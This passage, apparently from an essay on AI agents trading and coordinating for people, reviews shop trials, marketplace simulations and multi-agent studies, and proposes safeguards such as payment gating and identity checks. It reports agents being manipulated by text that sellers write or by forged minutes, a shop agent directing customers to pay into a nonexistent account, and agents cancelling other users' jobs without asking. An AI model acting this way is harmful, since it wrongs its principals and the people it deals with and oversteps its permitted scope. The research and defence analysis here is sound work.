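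The two shops also show why an agent's reliability towards its principal needs to be measured separately from its fairness towards the people it deals with. The journalists benefited greatly from dealing with Claudius, and customers would probably have rated it highly in a survey while the business was going bankrupt. In the office shop, Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, which could have hurt both the business and its customers.

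### Choosing among competing sellers

The office trials were small, and their participants mostly knew each other. To study larger markets of strangers, researchers have had to simulate them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source simulation in which one set of language-model agents buys for synthetic customers and another sells for synthetic businesses. The agents look for trading partners, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. In the paper, "search" refers only to finding businesses.

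According to *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft Research talk about the project, the strongest models chose well for customers under ideal conditions. Results got worse as the market grew, and the agents were vulnerable to manipulation and favored whoever responded fastest. Suppose a customer's agent gets a $120 quote for a bicycle repair after two seconds and a $90 quote after ten. If it takes the first acceptable offer, she pays $30 more than necessary. If most buying agents behave like this, repair shops will gain more from answering quickly than from charging less.

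This is a failure to compare the available options. An agent would avoid it by waiting for all the quotes and picking the best, without having to model the other side's replies. Manipulation is harder to prevent because the seller writes part of what the buyer's agent reads. Anthropic raises the same concern about markets like Project Deal, where a listing could contain text that causes an agent to act against its owner.

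In an economic analysis of AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that people who use agents weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Someone who pays $30 too much may still be content with her agent if it spares her an afternoon of phone calls. Project Deal recorded prices, deals and satisfaction, but not how much time people saved.

### One agent each or one agent for everyone

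When many people have agents, these can get in each other's way even if none of them is trying to win. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. It used 77 simulated scenarios in which users' requests competed for something shared but left room for compromise. No real users took part. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

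| What the users shared | Measure | One agent each | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

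The separate agents failed for several reasons. When they shared a computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four users to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading their messages. Someone had sent the special request to the paying agent in at least 94% of completed orders, but that agent had received it before paying in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. Unread requests were included in the final order much less often than read ones.

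None of these agents used a solver. Paliskara and colleagues computed the best possible use of the computing budget by checking every combination of jobs, but they used it only to score the results. A solver could have found that best use for the users if it had been given the value of each job. The agents had only the users' descriptions of deadlines and consequences, so somebody would first have had to turn those into numbers that everyone accepted.

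Results from the software queue suggest how much such an agreement is worth. When the researchers gave separate Opus 5 agents a release manager's priority order, the agents did about as well as a team with a leader, which reached 97% of the best plan. That is more than the single agent achieved, and it took no search. In most markets, though, nobody has the authority to rank what different people want.

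A good result for the group can also be unfair to some of its members. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher on group success than other runs of the same scenario. A Claude model judged whether the other users had agreed, and the team did not check its judgments against human ones.

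Sharing one agent is not an obvious solution for buying and selling either. It works best when the agent knows everything, but a seller who tells her reservation price to an agent that also serves the buyer has to trust it not to use that price against her.

### Safeguards for agent markets

Some of the proposed safeguards limit what an agent can do regardless of what anyone tells it, and the simplest is a spending limit. In Project Deal, each agent had $100 to spend, which kept the cost of a mistake small, although Anthropic did not test other limits. A cap enforced by the payment software would also have limited the losses in the newsroom. It would not have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, which was well within the budget.

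Identity checks address a different weakness. The chief executive agent was meant to protect the shop, but it had to rely on the same forged minutes as Claudius. A second language model adds little protection if it believes the same document as the first. Software that accepted policy changes only from a manager's verified account would have ignored the minutes, even if both agents believed them. Stern's report mentions no such check.

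The best evidence for a safeguard of this kind comes from *Worse Together*. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had gone wrong, some unchanged and some with a new safeguard. One safeguard blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, and another allowed only a lead agent to pay.

| Version | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.5% | 30.3% |
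| Only a lead agent can pay | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No payment before reading messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded when rerun with no safeguard. Compared with that baseline, the rule about messages clearly helped and the lead agent did not.

Written rules had mixed results. In the group orders, telling agents not to override each other or pay early helped somewhat, but they continued to do both. In the clinic, three instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. The most important one banned offering urgent patients a waiting list or any other alternative to a same-day appointment. Instructions seem to work when the agents' main problem is a recurring mistake that a designer can identify in advance.

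Binding offers would make it clear when an agent has committed its principal, as formal offers did in the simulations of Bergemann and colleagues. Participants in Project Deal honoured their agents' agreements, but they were colleagues who had signed up to do so. None had to enforce an agreement against a stranger, or against a company with more at stake than the price of a used bicycle. Anthropic notes that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist.

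Audits could reveal harm that the people affected cannot see. Project Deal suggests a method, which is to rerun the same sale with a different agent and compare the prices. A marketplace could do this regularly with simulated copies of real listings and tell customers how their agent performs. It would need customers' permission to reuse their private instructions, and the comparison would measure prices better than people's satisfaction with what they got.

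Market rules can remove some weaknesses that are difficult to train out of each agent. A marketplace could collect all the quotes that arrive within a minute and show them to the buyer's agent together, so that sellers gain nothing by answering first. Stock markets faced a similar problem when traders began competing on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys the batch auctions that economists proposed in response, which gather orders for a short time and settle them together. Prices take longer to reflect new information under this system. Aldridge also argues that the emerging technical standards for commerce between agents lack rules for deciding who gets scarce goods. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among agents whose users want different things.

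Even a well-designed market will sometimes harm people, who then need someone to put it right. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among several institutions, as existing markets do. Project Deal could leave open who settles disputes, because a participant with a complaint could talk to a colleague.
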